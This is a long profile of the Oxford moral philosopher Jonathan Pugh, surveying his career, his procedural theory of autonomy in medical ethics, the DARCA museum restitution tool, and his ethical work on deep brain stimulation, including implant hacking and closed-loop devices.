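# Jonathan Pugh of Oxford: his career, his theory of autonomy and his work on AI

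## Who is Jonathan Pugh, and what has he worked on at Oxford?

Jonathan Pugh is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. He is Deputy Director of Public Philosophy at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a research institute for ethics, and leads the Values and Society theme at Reuben College. He is best known for a 2020 book on autonomy in medical ethics, and most of his other writing is also on medical subjects, such as consent, brain implants, gene editing and vaccination. However, his current profile at the institute lists museum ethics as his particular focus.

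AI is a small part of his published work. PhilArchive, an online index of philosophy papers, has 58 entries under his name. Of the first fifty, about ten concern deep brain stimulation (treatment by electrodes implanted in the brain) and nearly as many concern Covid-19. None of these fifty has AI in its title. The closest to the subject is a 2017 paper on the tools that courts and psychiatrists use to estimate a person's risk of violence. The index also lists a 2024 review of a book on Black art that appears to be by another Jonathan Pugh.

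### The ideas he works with

Practical ethics is the branch of philosophy that applies moral argument to particular decisions, policies and technologies. It typically deals with problems where good moral reasons support opposing choices. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Full Academic Rationale for the Uehiro Decision Aid* (2025) briefly describes the method, which is to judge how strong each reason is, based partly on whether moral theories that otherwise disagree converge on it and partly on the facts.

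Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own decisions. Pugh (2020) points out in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* that its definition matters a great deal because Western medical ethics gives autonomous decisions so much authority. If a patient autonomously refuses treatment, doctors should normally respect the refusal even when they think it bad for the patient. An overly strict definition will therefore take decisions away from people who ought to have them, while an overly loose one will protect harmful choices that were never really the patient's own.

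Informed consent is permission for a treatment or study, given voluntarily by someone who understands what matters about it. Ethicists usually defend requiring it by appealing to autonomy.

Decision-making capacity is the set of mental abilities a person needs before the law treats a medical choice as theirs to make. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires, among other things, that the person can weigh the relevant information. Pugh cites a judge who found that a woman with anorexia lacked the capacity to refuse treatment because her fear of gaining weight prevented her from weighing the pros and cons of eating. He compares this with Lord Donaldson's earlier judgment that a competent patient may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Pugh thinks the two judgments are in tension but don't contradict each other, and he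 has kept returning to the issue. In a 2024 paper, he addresses the related puzzle that, if the standard of capacity rises with risk, a patient can have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

### From the doctorate to the present post

Pugh took his doctorate at Oxford, funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. His thesis, *Autonomy, rationality and contemporary bioethics* (2014), became the basis of the book. His supervisors were Julian Savulescu and Roger Crisp, and his examiners were Jeff McMahan and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, all well-known moral philosophers. In the book's acknowledgements, Pugh credits Savulescu with persuading him to take up a completely new topic when he arrived. He also thanks Derek Parfit, whose theory of reasons underlies much of the argument, for commenting on his drafts and advising him when he doubted that he could stay in medical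 ethics after the doctorate.

His Oxford profiles don't date the posts that followed, so their order has to be inferred from his publications and from how each profile describes his employer. According to the University of Oxford's *Jonathan Pugh*, an older tutor profile, he was a postdoctoral fellow on a Wellcome project called "Neurointerventions in Crime Prevention". The project examined the ethics of using treatments that act directly on the brain, such as some drugs, to stop people offending. Pugh published papers on the subject from 2016 to 2018, two of them with the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas. In one, he considered whether offering offenders a shorter sentence if they agree to treatment is coercive.

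He later held the Parfit-Radcliffe Richards fellowship, named after Parfit and the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards. Reuben College interviewed him during that fellowship for *Values & Society insights with Dr Jonathan Pugh*. The interview dates from before October 2024, since it lists his employer as the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. He also worked for the UK Pandemic Ethics Accelerator, a research project on the ethics of the pandemic. According to a later University of Oxford profile, also titled *Jonathan Pugh*, he did this before his role on the master's course in practical ethics. His pandemic papers run from 2020 to 2023 and cover questions such as how to share ventilators between hospitals, and whether a government may rely on a rapid test that missed over half of the positive cases in a pilot trial.

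The Centre became the Institute on 1 October 2024, with Crisp as founding director. The Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit, had supported the Centre since 2003 and now made a much larger commitment, which paid for fellowships, senior posts and scholarships. The Institute was to bring in researchers from many disciplines and focus more on public engagement and policy, including "ethics consultancy" for outside groups, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024). The Centre had belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, according to Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer 'how should we live?'* (2024), while the Institute belongs to the Humanities Division, a level higher in the university.

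Pugh was still a Senior Research Fellow in 2025, according to the author notes to *Call the midwife*, an essay he wrote with Crisp and Katrien Devolder. Devolder is the Institute's Director of Public Philosophy, and Pugh is now her deputy. He is also principal investigator on a project about predictive technologies and insurance, and he has taught a course module on data ethics.

### Joint papers with Julian Savulescu

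Savulescu supervised Pugh and later became his most frequent co-author. At least two dozen of the PhilArchive entries carry both names. Savulescu holds the Uehiro Chair in Practical Ethics at Oxford and directs a centre for biomedical ethics at the National University of Singapore. Many of the joint papers deal with brain stimulation, but three on other subjects give an idea of the range.

The earliest, from 2013, is about human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities beyond the normal. Pugh, Savulescu and Guy Kahane started from an essay in which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing value. Roughly, this means we have a reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Cohen had not developed this idea into a case against enhancement, so the three did. If human beings are valuable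 as they are, perhaps we should not replace them with improved ones. Pugh and his colleagues judged this argument better in several ways than existing objections, but argued that it still cannot support a sweeping rejection of enhancement. A bias might fall short here because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Pugh took a similar approach to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in a 2015 paper he wrote alone, arguing that liberal critics had misread Habermas's worries about genetic enhancement and the future child's autonomy.

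The gene-editing paper of 2015 is much blunter. A research team had just published the first study to edit genes in human embryos, and commentaries in *Nature* and *Science* had called on scientists to discourage or stop such work. Savulescu, Pugh, Douglas and Chris Gyngell replied that there is a moral imperative to continue, which is a stronger claim than that the research is permissible. If they are right, people who want a halt have to justify it rather than treat it as the safe default.

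In the third paper, from 2022, Pugh, Savulescu, Rebecca Brown and Dominic Wilkinson argued that, on the evidence available, Covid-19 vaccine mandates should have exempted anyone who could prove immunity from an earlier infection. If a mandate's purpose is protection, and a person is already protected, compelling them to be vaccinated needs some further reason. They distinguished this argument from two claims they reject, that natural immunity is superior because it is natural and that catching the disease is a better way to become immune than vaccination. When petitioners later asked the US Supreme Court to consider the same issue, the four wrote a short report on the case.

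Pugh does not oppose all compulsion. In 2020 he, Douglas and Lisa Forsberg argued that if lockdown and quarantine were justified, there was a case for the law to be similarly permissive about compulsory treatment and vaccination. The two positions are reasonably consistent if the test in each case is whether compulsion achieves something that a milder policy would not. In 2023 he and three co-authors proposed criteria for mandates for healthcare workers, including that no less restrictive alternative offers comparable benefits.

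The first fifty entries on PhilArchive include no paper that Pugh wrote with Brian Earp or Sebastian Porsdam Mann, with whom Savulescu has also written about personalised language models.

### The museum decision aid

Pugh's largest piece of policy work is the Decision Aid for the Restitution of Cultural Artefacts (DARCA), a free online tool for museum trustees who receive a request to return an object. He led the project with Alexander Herman, director of the Institute of Art and Law, and they formally launched the tool at Reuben College on 6 March 2026.

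The need for it came partly from the law. Under section 106 of the Charities Act 2011, trustees in England and Wales can ask the Charity Commission to approve a transfer of property that they believe they are morally obliged to make. Existing guidance covered how to reach such a decision by gathering evidence, consulting the people involved and being open about the process. It offered much less on how to weigh the moral considerations against one another.

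The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes two obligations that can conflict. Trustees may have a duty to return an object, out of respect for a claim to it or to repair a historical injustice, but they may also have a duty to keep it so that the public can see and study it. The Institute counts an act as an obligation only when the moral reasons for it are so strong that failing to do it, without justification or excuse, is a failure of duty. Acts that would merely be admirable don't qualify. The Institute notes that some public arguments for restitution use language too weak to establish a duty, and cites the British actor and writer Stephen Fry, who called returning the Parthenon Marbles to Greece "a classy act".

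Users answer four questions about the case for return: whether the removal was morally illegitimate, whether the object mattered to the claimant or to the community that lost it, how closely the claimant is connected to that removal, and whether the object has genuine and lasting value for the claimant's culture. Seven more questions cover the case for keeping it, including the object's safety after return, public access, and whether the museum has acquired a legitimate expectation of retaining it. Users who are worried about safety must say whether the worry arises from what the claimant regards as respectful treatment, such as leaving the object to decay because custom requires it. A twelfth question lets users add anything specific to their case. They need only a reasonable basis for each answer, meaning that the information as a whole makes it more likely than not.

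Much of the literature relies on the idea of cultural property, which the philosopher Janna Thompson defines as an object that a group acquired legitimately, or later came to hold legitimately, and that plays an important role in the group's religious, cultural or political life. Critics object that this definition leaves out loosely organised groups, or doubt that anyone can own such objects at all. The DARCA team therefore gives weight to reparation as a separate ground for claims. People who were only the guardians of an object can still be victims if someone wrongfully took it from them, so a claim for reparation can succeed without settling who owned the object.

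The Institute says that DARCA does not steer users towards an answer. This is hard to accept entirely, because the tool runs on what the Institute calls an "ethical algorithm", and any rule that turns eleven answers into a judgement of strength depends on some view of how much each answer counts. The Institute does publish the logic, so trustees can see where they disagree with it.

Returning Heritage's *New online tool will help museums assess a moral claim for restitution* (2026) reports an early outside test of DARCA on a silver monstrance, a vessel for displaying the consecrated host, from the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. Thieves took it from a Spanish church in 1890, and the museum has sent it back only on a long-term loan. The test found a strong general basis for an obligation to return it. But the testers chose the monstrance because they thought the moral case was beyond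 dispute, so the result shows little about how the tool handles contested claims. The museum also cannot act on the result, because the provisions that allow transfers on moral grounds still exclude England's national collections.

### Philosophers as midwives

*Call the midwife* (Crisp, Devolder and Pugh, 2025) sets out the thinking behind DARCA. The title comes from Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife helping other people give birth to their ideas. Crisp, Devolder and Pugh want philosophers to help policymakers in the same way, by clarifying the concepts, setting out the arguments on each side and pointing out weaknesses, while leaving the decision to the policymakers. They think this is most useful where a debate has become so politicised that neither side will admit a weakness in its position. DARCA is their main example.

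Crisp and colleagues propose that employers should require all philosophers, or at least most, to take part in public life, under a national strategy imposed by the education ministry. They consider the objection that academic philosophy would suffer, and reply that fewer papers need not mean slower progress, that contact with practical problems would improve the papers, and that the public may reasonably expect something back for funding much of the research. Even if the objection is right, they think the public benefit outweighs the loss.

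They offer little evidence for that last judgement, and their own historical examples don't quite fit the midwife model. The philosophers they credit with changing the world, among them Mary Wollstonecraft on equality for women and Peter Singer on animals, were mostly advocates who argued for a conclusion. They acknowledge both roles, and call the midwife's "arguably more powerful". Pugh has played both. He told policymakers what they ought to do about embryo research and natural immunity, and he has helped build a tool for museum trustees to work out for themselves what they ought to do.

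## What does his 2020 book say a decision needs to be autonomous?

Medical ethicists have often taken it as obvious that autonomy and rationality go together, but Lord Donaldson's judgment lets competent patients refuse treatment without any rational basis. Pugh begins his book with the worry that these two views may be incompatible. He uses "rational" in a weaker sense than choosing whatever is best for you. Tying autonomy to that stronger sense would give the decision to whoever knows best, usually the doctor. Pugh's theory is procedural, so a decision counts as autonomous because of how the person reached it, whatever they chose. He takes this from John Stuart Mill, who valued people's own ways of living partly because they are their own.

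Pugh starts from the account most common in medical ethics, which comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. On that account, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. Pugh largely accepts the first two conditions. He objects to the third because Beauchamp and Childress list controlling influences, such as coercion, manipulation and addiction, without explaining what is wrong with them. Control can't be the whole problem, since people who act from love often feel they have no choice, and we don't usually think they lack autonomy.

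One of his main examples is Jane, a drug addict who values her career and family, knows that drugs will destroy both, and feels alienated from her actions whenever she takes them. She understands her situation and nobody is forcing her, but her desire for drugs doesn't seem to be really hers. Pugh spends much of the book trying to explain what that means.

### Rational beliefs

For Pugh, a belief is rational if the person forms and keeps it by responding to evidence, reasoning validly and staying broadly consistent. He borrows an example of an irrational belief from Savulescu and Richard Momeyer. A patient knows that anaesthesia carries a risk of death and that his operation requires an anaesthetic. He concludes that the operation will probably kill him, which doesn't follow from what he knows.

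Rational beliefs can be false, as when you reasonably believe that your tap water is safe on the one day when it isn't. Irrational beliefs can also be true, as when a man with a delusion that his wife is unfaithful happens to be right. Autonomy can't require all our beliefs to be true, because then nobody would be autonomous, but Pugh thinks that each decision requires certain true beliefs, which he calls "decisionally necessary". A man who agrees to a vasectomy without knowing that it will make him infertile has not decided autonomously, and Pugh doubts that he has even consented to a vasectomy. But a patient who wrongly expects an operation to succeed can still choose it autonomously.

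A patient must be able to apply the facts to her own case as well as know them. The philosopher Rebecca Walker describes Maureen, who has HIV and refuses medication that would greatly improve her chances. Maureen accepts the statistics but thinks they have nothing to do with her, because either she will die in the next ten years or she won't.

### Rational desires

Pugh counts a desire as rational if the person's beliefs, if they were true, would give them a reason to want the thing. He illustrates this with two smokers adapted from Parfit. Alice believes, against all the evidence, that smoking will improve her health, and wants to smoke for that reason. Her belief is irrational, but her desire makes sense given the belief. Rosie correctly believes that smoking will damage her health and wants to smoke because of this. Her desire is irrational even though her belief is sound, because damage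 to her health gives her no reason to smoke.

Some philosophers would deny that Rosie is irrational. Subjectivists hold that all our reasons to act come ultimately from what we want, so a basic desire can't be mistaken. Pugh sides with Parfit's objectivism, on which reasons come from facts that make something worth wanting. He doesn't defend this view at length and refers readers to Parfit, who argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony whether or not they want to. Readers who reject objectivism will have trouble accepting much of what follows.

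Pugh tries to keep his objectivism from giving doctors a licence to tell patients what is good for them. He says health and pleasure are both good, but there is no precise truth about how much of one is worth how much of the other. Jim, who knows the risks and smokes because he cares more about the pleasure than about a longer life, can therefore be autonomous. Jimmy agrees that he has stronger reasons to stop, but smokes anyway. Pugh finds it much harder to call him autonomous, because his behaviour doesn't follow from his own judgement.

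He also excludes mere whims, where the person sees no reason for or against what they do. So a patient who refuses treatment for no reason is not deciding autonomously, even though Lord Donaldson's judgment protects the refusal.

### What makes a motive the person's own

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential answer to cases like Jane's. She wants drugs, but she also has a second-order desire, a desire about her desires, not to act on that want. On Frankfurt's view, our will is free when we act on the desires we want to act on. But it is unclear why Jane's second-order desire should count as what she really wants. If it needs support from a third desire, that desire needs support too, and so on without end. If it needs no support, relying on it seems arbitrary.

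Pugh adapts a theory from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom. She calls it a preference when someone wants a particular desire to move them because they think its object is good. A preference is the person's own if it fits with the rest of their "character system", meaning their other preferences and the things they accept as true. These elements support one another, so none of them has to be the foundation. They also tend to last, and the person can defend them with reasons. A character can still change, but gradually, as sailors might rebuild a raft while floating on it.

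Pugh modifies Ekstrom's theory. She requires only that people's beliefs fit their own idea of what is true, whereas he requires the beliefs to be rational, including beliefs about what is valuable. His example is a depressed patient who endorses his own wish to die because he thinks his life is worthless. The patient can't say why he thinks this, and he doesn't respond to evidence that people care about him. Pugh adds that a wish to die can be rational, and that a psychiatric diagnosis doesn't by itself show a lack of autonomy.

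The other change makes the theory more lenient. Ekstrom requires an autonomous person to choose the more valuable option, while Pugh requires only a sufficient reason. Someone who thinks that time with his family would be slightly more valuable than a medical career can still choose the career autonomously. This makes Jimmy's case less clear. His decision to smoke may be autonomous if he thinks his reasons to stop are only a little stronger than his reasons to continue, but not if he thinks they are much stronger. Pugh doesn't say how much stronger they must be to make the decision non-autonomous.

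The theory still requires people to have evaluated their motives at some point, even if only unconsciously. Someone who has never evaluated a central part of their character is not autonomous with respect to it, which Pugh admits may be hard to accept. Because unconscious evaluation counts, it is difficult to know how many people fail this requirement.

### Acting on the decision

Everything so far concerns decisional autonomy, which is autonomy in forming a decision. Pugh thinks we also need practical autonomy, the ability to act on that decision. For example, a ban on euthanasia seems to reduce a terminally ill person's autonomy even if they decided autonomously to end their suffering. John Christman, another theorist of autonomy, objects that such obstacles make us less free but no less autonomous. He points out that people often fail to complete their plans.

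Pugh replies that practical autonomy requires only a fair chance of success. For abilities that come in degrees, such as intelligence, he proposes that a person has enough if they would reach their goal in at least one situation close to the real one, with exactly the same level of ability. They can meet this test even if they actually fail.

More freedom doesn't always make a person more autonomous. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without swimming to his death, and untying him would defeat his purpose. Once a person has decided on an end, the freedom that matters is the freedom to pursue it.

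The practical side also helps to explain why an autonomous decision requires some true beliefs. False beliefs can keep people from their goals as effectively as a locked door. If the man in the vasectomy example hopes to have children, being free to act as he chooses will not get him what he wants.

### Deception, manipulation and coercion

In Pugh's view, deception undermines autonomy when it leaves a person without a belief they need for the decision, even if the deception isn't deliberate. He describes a patient, Maurice, who has motor neurone disease. Maurice's doctor tells him only that he will grow weaker and that the staff will make him "as comfortable as possible", and Maurice concludes that his condition isn't very serious. The doctor may have meant well, but Maurice is no better placed to plan his life than if the doctor had lied. Pugh uses "deception" more broadly here than most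 people do, and he accepts that deliberate deceivers are usually more to blame.

Manipulation can work on motives or on beliefs. A doctor who tells a reluctant patient that all the other patients do as they are told is exploiting the wish to conform. Saying "Think of your family" is not manipulation if it makes the patient notice a real reason. Manipulation of beliefs often exploits known biases, and Pugh takes an example from Savulescu about lung cancer. Surgery kills 10 per cent of patients straight away and radiotherapy kills none, but after five years 66 per cent of surgery patients have died, compared with 78 per cent of radiotherapy patients. Far more patients choose surgery when doctors give the odds of surviving instead of the odds of dying. Since doctors have to present the odds in some way, Pugh suggests that they then ask patients to explain their choice.

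Pugh thinks people can come to own a desire that someone else planted, if they later reflect on it and endorse it in light of their other values. He takes this further than many philosophers would. In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, brainwashers secretly give Beth, an unproductive philosopher, all the values of her hard-working colleague Ann, and Beth embraces her new life. Mele thinks she lacks autonomy, but Pugh thinks she has it and that the brainwashers have harmed her identity, by in effect replacing her with someone else. He argues that we all absorb values in childhood that we didn't choose and can't shed, so a test that ruled out Beth's autonomy would rule out ours too.

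He also imagines Beth refusing brain surgery that would prevent paralysis but slightly reduce her intelligence, and says she can clearly do so autonomously. This example is less persuasive. Doctors might have to respect Beth's refusal simply because there is no longer anyone else to ask.

Coercion is harder to explain, because its victims often meet all the conditions described so far. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber understands the situation and sensibly prefers losing money to dying. In Pugh's example, Alan must choose between severe pain from an illness and a painkiller that makes his hair fall out. Bernie has no illness, but someone threatens to inflict similar pain on him unless he takes a drug with the same side effect. The two men's options are equally bad, but only Bernie's consent to the drug seems invalid.

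So Pugh also requires freedom from domination. Someone who makes a threat controls all of the victim's options, which are to comply or suffer the penalty. An offer usually leaves people free to carry on as before, but not if the person making it also created the recipient's plight. An example is a slave-owner who offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour.

This has an uncomfortable result in a case from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a millionaire offers to pay for surgery to save a woman's child if she becomes his mistress. Pugh considers her consent valid because the millionaire didn't cause the illness, though the deal may well be exploitative. He points out that if we stopped her and did nothing else, the child would die, and we could hardly claim to have protected her autonomy.

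### Two refusals of a blood transfusion

Suppose two patients refuse blood transfusions they need to survive. Anna refuses because she falsely believes that donated blood usually carries HIV. Ruth refuses because she is a Jehovah's Witness and has long put obedience to God above survival.

Anna's desire passes the test for rational desires in the same way as Alice's, because she would have a reason to refuse if her belief were true. The desire also fits with her other values, since she wants to live. But her refusal isn't autonomous, because of the false belief behind it. If she keeps believing it despite good evidence, the belief is irrational. If a normally reliable nurse misinformed her, the belief may be rational, but she still doesn't understand which option serves her own goal. A false belief about something trivial, such as where the blood was stored, wouldn't affect her autonomy.

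Ruth knows that the transfusion would probably save her. Her refusal fits the rest of her character, and it doesn't matter that she learned her values from her parents. Pugh also doesn't require her to rank survival first. If her congregation had threatened to expel her, she might have been coerced, but only if she refused because of the threat.

The remaining question is whether the beliefs behind Ruth's faith are rational. Pugh uses the Witness example to show that the answer can depend on what "rational" means. If Ruth believes that a transfusion would deprive her of eternal bliss, it is rational for her to refuse it, but the belief itself may or may not be rational. His conditions contain no explicit exemption for religion. Even if Ruth makes no prediction about the afterlife and simply values obedience, she has to be open to reasons for and against that value. In a later chapter, Pugh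 discusses whether faith is a kind of belief at all. If it isn't, the usual standards of evidence may not apply to it in the same way. His account therefore supports Ruth's autonomy if she holds her faith in a way that meets these standards or falls outside them.

Whether doctors may give the transfusion anyway is a separate question. Pugh says autonomous people have considerable but not complete authority over their own lives. When a harmful decision isn't autonomous, he says only that it is far less clear that others should respect it. He also thinks that respecting a person's long-term, or global, autonomy can conflict with respecting a single decision.

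The obvious first step with Anna is to correct her mistake. Pugh would let doctors go further and argue with patients about values, as long as they give reasons and don't just try to wear the patient down. His example is someone who refuses a life-saving injection for anaphylactic shock because it will hurt a little. If Anna still refuses, the legal question is whether she has capacity. Capacity concerns her abilities, and a person with the necessary abilities can still make a decision based on a mistake. So she might have a legal right to refuse even though her refusal isn't autonomous.

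### Consent and capacity

If informed consent exists to protect autonomy, information is material when patients can't decide autonomously without it. Material information is much less than everything the doctor knows. English courts used to ask mainly whether a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed a risk. The Supreme Court changed this in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Information is now material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably care about it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

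Pugh notes that the test relies on an idea of rationality. Its focus on the particular patient suits his theory especially well, since what people need to know depends on what they care about. A small risk to the voice may be decisive for a singer and trivial for someone else. In everyday life we are partly responsible for informing ourselves, but Pugh explains that much of this burden falls on doctors in medicine because patients know far less and have to rely on them. An honest omission can damage a patient's autonomy as much as a lie, although the law may treat the lie as battery and the omission as negligence.

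The theory matters most for capacity in cases such as anorexia. Some patients know that they are dangerously underweight and still want to stay thin more than anything else. A subjectivist would have to call their refusal of food rational. Pugh asks whether the patient believes that a low weight is good in some way, and whether she holds that belief rationally. He allows that some of these patients may experience the disorder as part of who they are. The philosopher Jillian Craigie has pointed out that some patients later regret both their refusal and the values behind it, which complicates these cases further.

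Doctors could mistake a patient's disagreement for irrationality. Pugh's main safeguard is to judge patients by their own values, but he also requires those values to be rational, so an assessor can still question them. This is where his theory is most open to the charge of paternalism, and he spends much of his chapter on capacity answering it.

### Walker's rival account and Killmister's objection

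Walker also thinks that irrational choices aren't autonomous, but she gives the simpler explanation that they rest on an error. Pugh replies that this explanation is incomplete, since she accepts that people can choose autonomously on the basis of false beliefs they hold rationally. In his view, rationality not only prevents errors but also connects a decision to the person's own character.

They also disagree about goals. Walker treats some goals as neither rational nor irrational, such as a healthy man's wish to lose ten pounds. Pugh points out that the same wish would be irrational in someone who was starving. Walker thinks reason requires or forbids other goals for all human beings, and she gives self-destruction as an example of a forbidden one. Pugh thinks this comes close to dictating what autonomous people must value. If Ruth's refusal counts as self-destruction, it would be irrational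 on Walker's account, however carefully Ruth had thought about it. Walker's theory does have the advantage of needing no account of the true self.

In the book, Pugh answers an important objection to theories of this kind from the philosopher Suzy Killmister. She describes people who think one of their own motives is irrational but act on it because they see it as part of who they are. Pugh applies this to an anorexic patient's desire not to eat. Killmister would say that the patient is autonomous in one respect but not in another, and that most theories can't explain this. The philosophy journal *Utilitas* published a review of the book, *Jonathan Pugh, Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics* (2022).

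Pugh replies that the mixed verdict assumes both that people have a fixed true self, which can include things they reject, and that being true to this self is valuable enough to compete with goods such as survival. He doubts both assumptions, but can accept the verdict if they are correct. On his own view, a part of her character that the patient considers worthless isn't authentic and can't make her decision autonomous. But if she means only that other people would call her desire irrational, she disagrees with them and may be fully autonomous. In practice, it could be very hard to tell which she means.

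## How did he get from brain implants to AI?

Pugh came to AI from research on medical devices. By late 2020 he had spent three years leading research into the ethics of experimental deep brain stimulation and of "neuro-hacking" (interfering with the software in brain implants), according to the University of Oxford's page for *Does AI threaten Human Autonomy?*, a seminar at which he spoke. He worked with specialists in neurosurgery and cybersecurity.

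The subject overlaps with his book, because doctors have tried brain stimulation as a treatment for anorexia. It is already hard to say whether a patient's wish not to eat is really hers, and it is harder once an electrode can change that wish. In a 2015 paper listed on PhilArchive, he, Savulescu and Hannah Maslen distinguish three ways the treatment might work and argue that each raises different ethical questions.

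### Outside control of an implant

In deep brain stimulation, wires under the skin connect electrodes in the brain to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The best settings vary from patient to patient, so doctors adjust the generator wirelessly, and patients can change some settings within limits. Surgeons have treated tens of thousands of people this way for conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

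In *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, including Savulescu and the neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz, consider what would happen to a patient's autonomy if somebody else took control of their brain stimulator. They knew of no such attack, but thought one plausible enough to think about in advance, given documented attacks on pacemakers and insulin pumps.

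Pugh and his colleagues think the natural answer, that the patient loses autonomy, is partly true but too simple. The implant may be what gives the patient much of their autonomy, and outside control could improve one aspect of autonomy while damaging another. They work through three imaginary patients to show where theories of autonomy disagree, without defending a single theory.

Alex has Parkinson's disease, and a malicious stranger can switch off the stimulation that lets him move normally. He can still decide what to do, so the main damage is to his practical autonomy. Pugh and his co-authors don't think this is especially new, because hacking a pacemaker could do the same. They add that switching the device on against a patient's wishes is also a loss, even if the patient then moves better. They compare such a patient to one who refuses painkillers because she would rather be in pain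 than confused.

Betty has severe anorexia. Brain stimulation seems to help her eat, but she wants to stop it because she regards the anorexia as part of who she is, and her worried parents wonder about taking control of the device. On some theories, a desire only has to be one she endorses when she reflects on it. If Betty, once stimulated, endorses her wish to eat, she eats autonomously. On other theories, it also matters where the desire came from, and Betty may well object to having acquired it this way. Another question is whether to follow the wishes she has with stimulation or those she has without it.

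The paper leaves Betty's case open. Pugh argues in his book that people can come to own desires that someone else planted in them, which suggests a partial answer. By that reasoning, Betty's wish to eat could become her own. But this wouldn't justify what her parents did. She had refused, and an intervention isn't acceptable just because the person who comes out of it approves.

Carl also has Parkinson's. Stimulation makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home. A hacker turns it on while he is running errands, and he sexually harasses a person in the street. Afterwards he feels no different, and he begins to doubt whether he can ever be sure that his actions are his own. If hacking became common and hard to detect, everyone with an implant would have reason for the same doubt, and a device that doctors use to improve patients' autonomy would make that autonomy uncertain.

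Pugh and his co-authors connect Carl's case to freedom from domination, which Pugh also uses in the book to explain coercion. A slave with a kind owner lacks this freedom even if the owner never gives an order, because the owner could. Similarly, an insecure implant might leave a patient dominated even if nobody ever attacks it. This gives manufacturers and hospitals a reason to improve security before anything goes wrong. Power counts as domination only if it is arbitrary. A patient's own doctors can also change the settings, but consent and professional rules constrain them in a way that they don't constrain a hacker.

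### Giving up control on purpose

The most important case for his later work on AI involved a real patient, a man with severe Parkinson's disease. Without stimulation he was bedridden, but with it he became manic and lost the capacity to make medical decisions. His doctors asked him to choose while the device was off and he was competent. He chose stimulation, although it meant being committed to a psychiatric ward.

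Pugh and his colleagues analyse the case using a distinction from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. Local autonomy is autonomy in a single decision or act, while global autonomy covers long-term goals and extended periods. The man made a locally autonomous decision that would take away his ability to make such decisions later. He made it because his most important goal was to avoid spending the rest of his life in bed, so the choice arguably served his global autonomy. They compare him to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast.

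They end with "closed-loop" implants, which read signals from the brain and use an algorithm to decide when to stimulate. Here too the patient no longer makes the decision, but has agreed to this beforehand. They ask, without answering, whether replacing a patient's judgement with an algorithm, with consent, is always more respectful than a well-meaning person taking over without consent. Such an algorithm need not be very sophisticated, but it raises the question Pugh later took up about AI, of what people can hand over to a machine without losing their autonomy. The two fields have since moved closer together. In July the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) announced a project on brain-computer interfaces and their convergence with AI and quantum computing.

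### Claims about personality change

Pugh's other main topic in this area was the claim that deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities. In interview studies from the early 2000s, some Parkinson's patients said that they no longer felt like themselves after treatment, and ethicists wrote a great deal about it. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues objected that the debate had gone far beyond the evidence. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues took the criticism seriously and discussed which trial designs could help, though their subtitle describes the bubble around the debate as deflated, "but not Bursting". The evidence was still weak in 2021, when *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, by Wilt, Merner and colleagues, listed the lack of randomised trials among the general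 limitations of the research.

In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) asks why such changes would matter, leaving aside whether stimulation causes them. He thinks ethicists have confused several different ideas, such as identity, authenticity and autonomy.

When patients say they have become "a different person", they could mean that the earlier person no longer exists. Pugh considers this very unlikely. On Parfit's account, a person survives as long as at least about half the normal number of psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, carry over from day to day. Stimulation rarely breaks that many connections. On the view that we are essentially living animals, it couldn't end anyone's identity without killing them.

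More plausibly, stimulation disrupts the story people tell about who they are. The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks this can happen because patients may be unable to explain a change that came directly from a device. Françoise Baylis replies that they can explain it, because they agreed to the treatment. She also points out that illness and many other events disrupt people's stories, so stimulation may not be special.

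Asking patients whether they like the changes doesn't settle the matter either. In Gilbert's interviews, some patients felt they had lost themselves, while others felt the treatment had restored who they were before the disease. Other patients disliked a change but still thought it reflected who they really were.

Pugh thinks the most important distinction for consent is between changes in behaviour and changes in values. One elderly patient became aggressively hypersexual under stimulation. Once the urges had passed, he said that he couldn't control them and didn't want them. He acted without autonomy, but a patient like him can still judge whether the treatment is worth this side effect. A patient whose values change may judge the treatment itself differently. Doctors would then have to decide which values to respect, and Pugh doubts that they can always do so using current ideas of autonomy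 in medical ethics. The limited evidence on patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder suggests that stimulation changes their behaviour but not their basic values.

Relatives often notice changes that patients miss, and some philosophers would give their view considerable weight. Pugh is wary of this because psychologists have found that people tend to assume someone's "true self" is good, so relatives may call a change authentic when they approve of it. He recommends that researchers interview patients, carers and families before and after treatment, ask about values as well as behaviour, and avoid assuming that a change is a problem. His case for interviews is fairly strong, because in one study of 27 Parkinson's patients, standard personality questionnaires missed important changes that came up in conversation.

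### His later view of consent

Pugh has continued to write about the brain since turning to AI. In *Nuanced clinical neuroethics* (2025), he comments on a book by the philosopher Joshua May. In *Précis of Neuroethics*, May recommends "cautious optimism" about brain interventions and says that people with mental disorders often have more agency than others recognise. May relies on valid consent to address some of the ethical problems. Pugh responds that getting consent can be complicated when patients are vulnerable in various ways.

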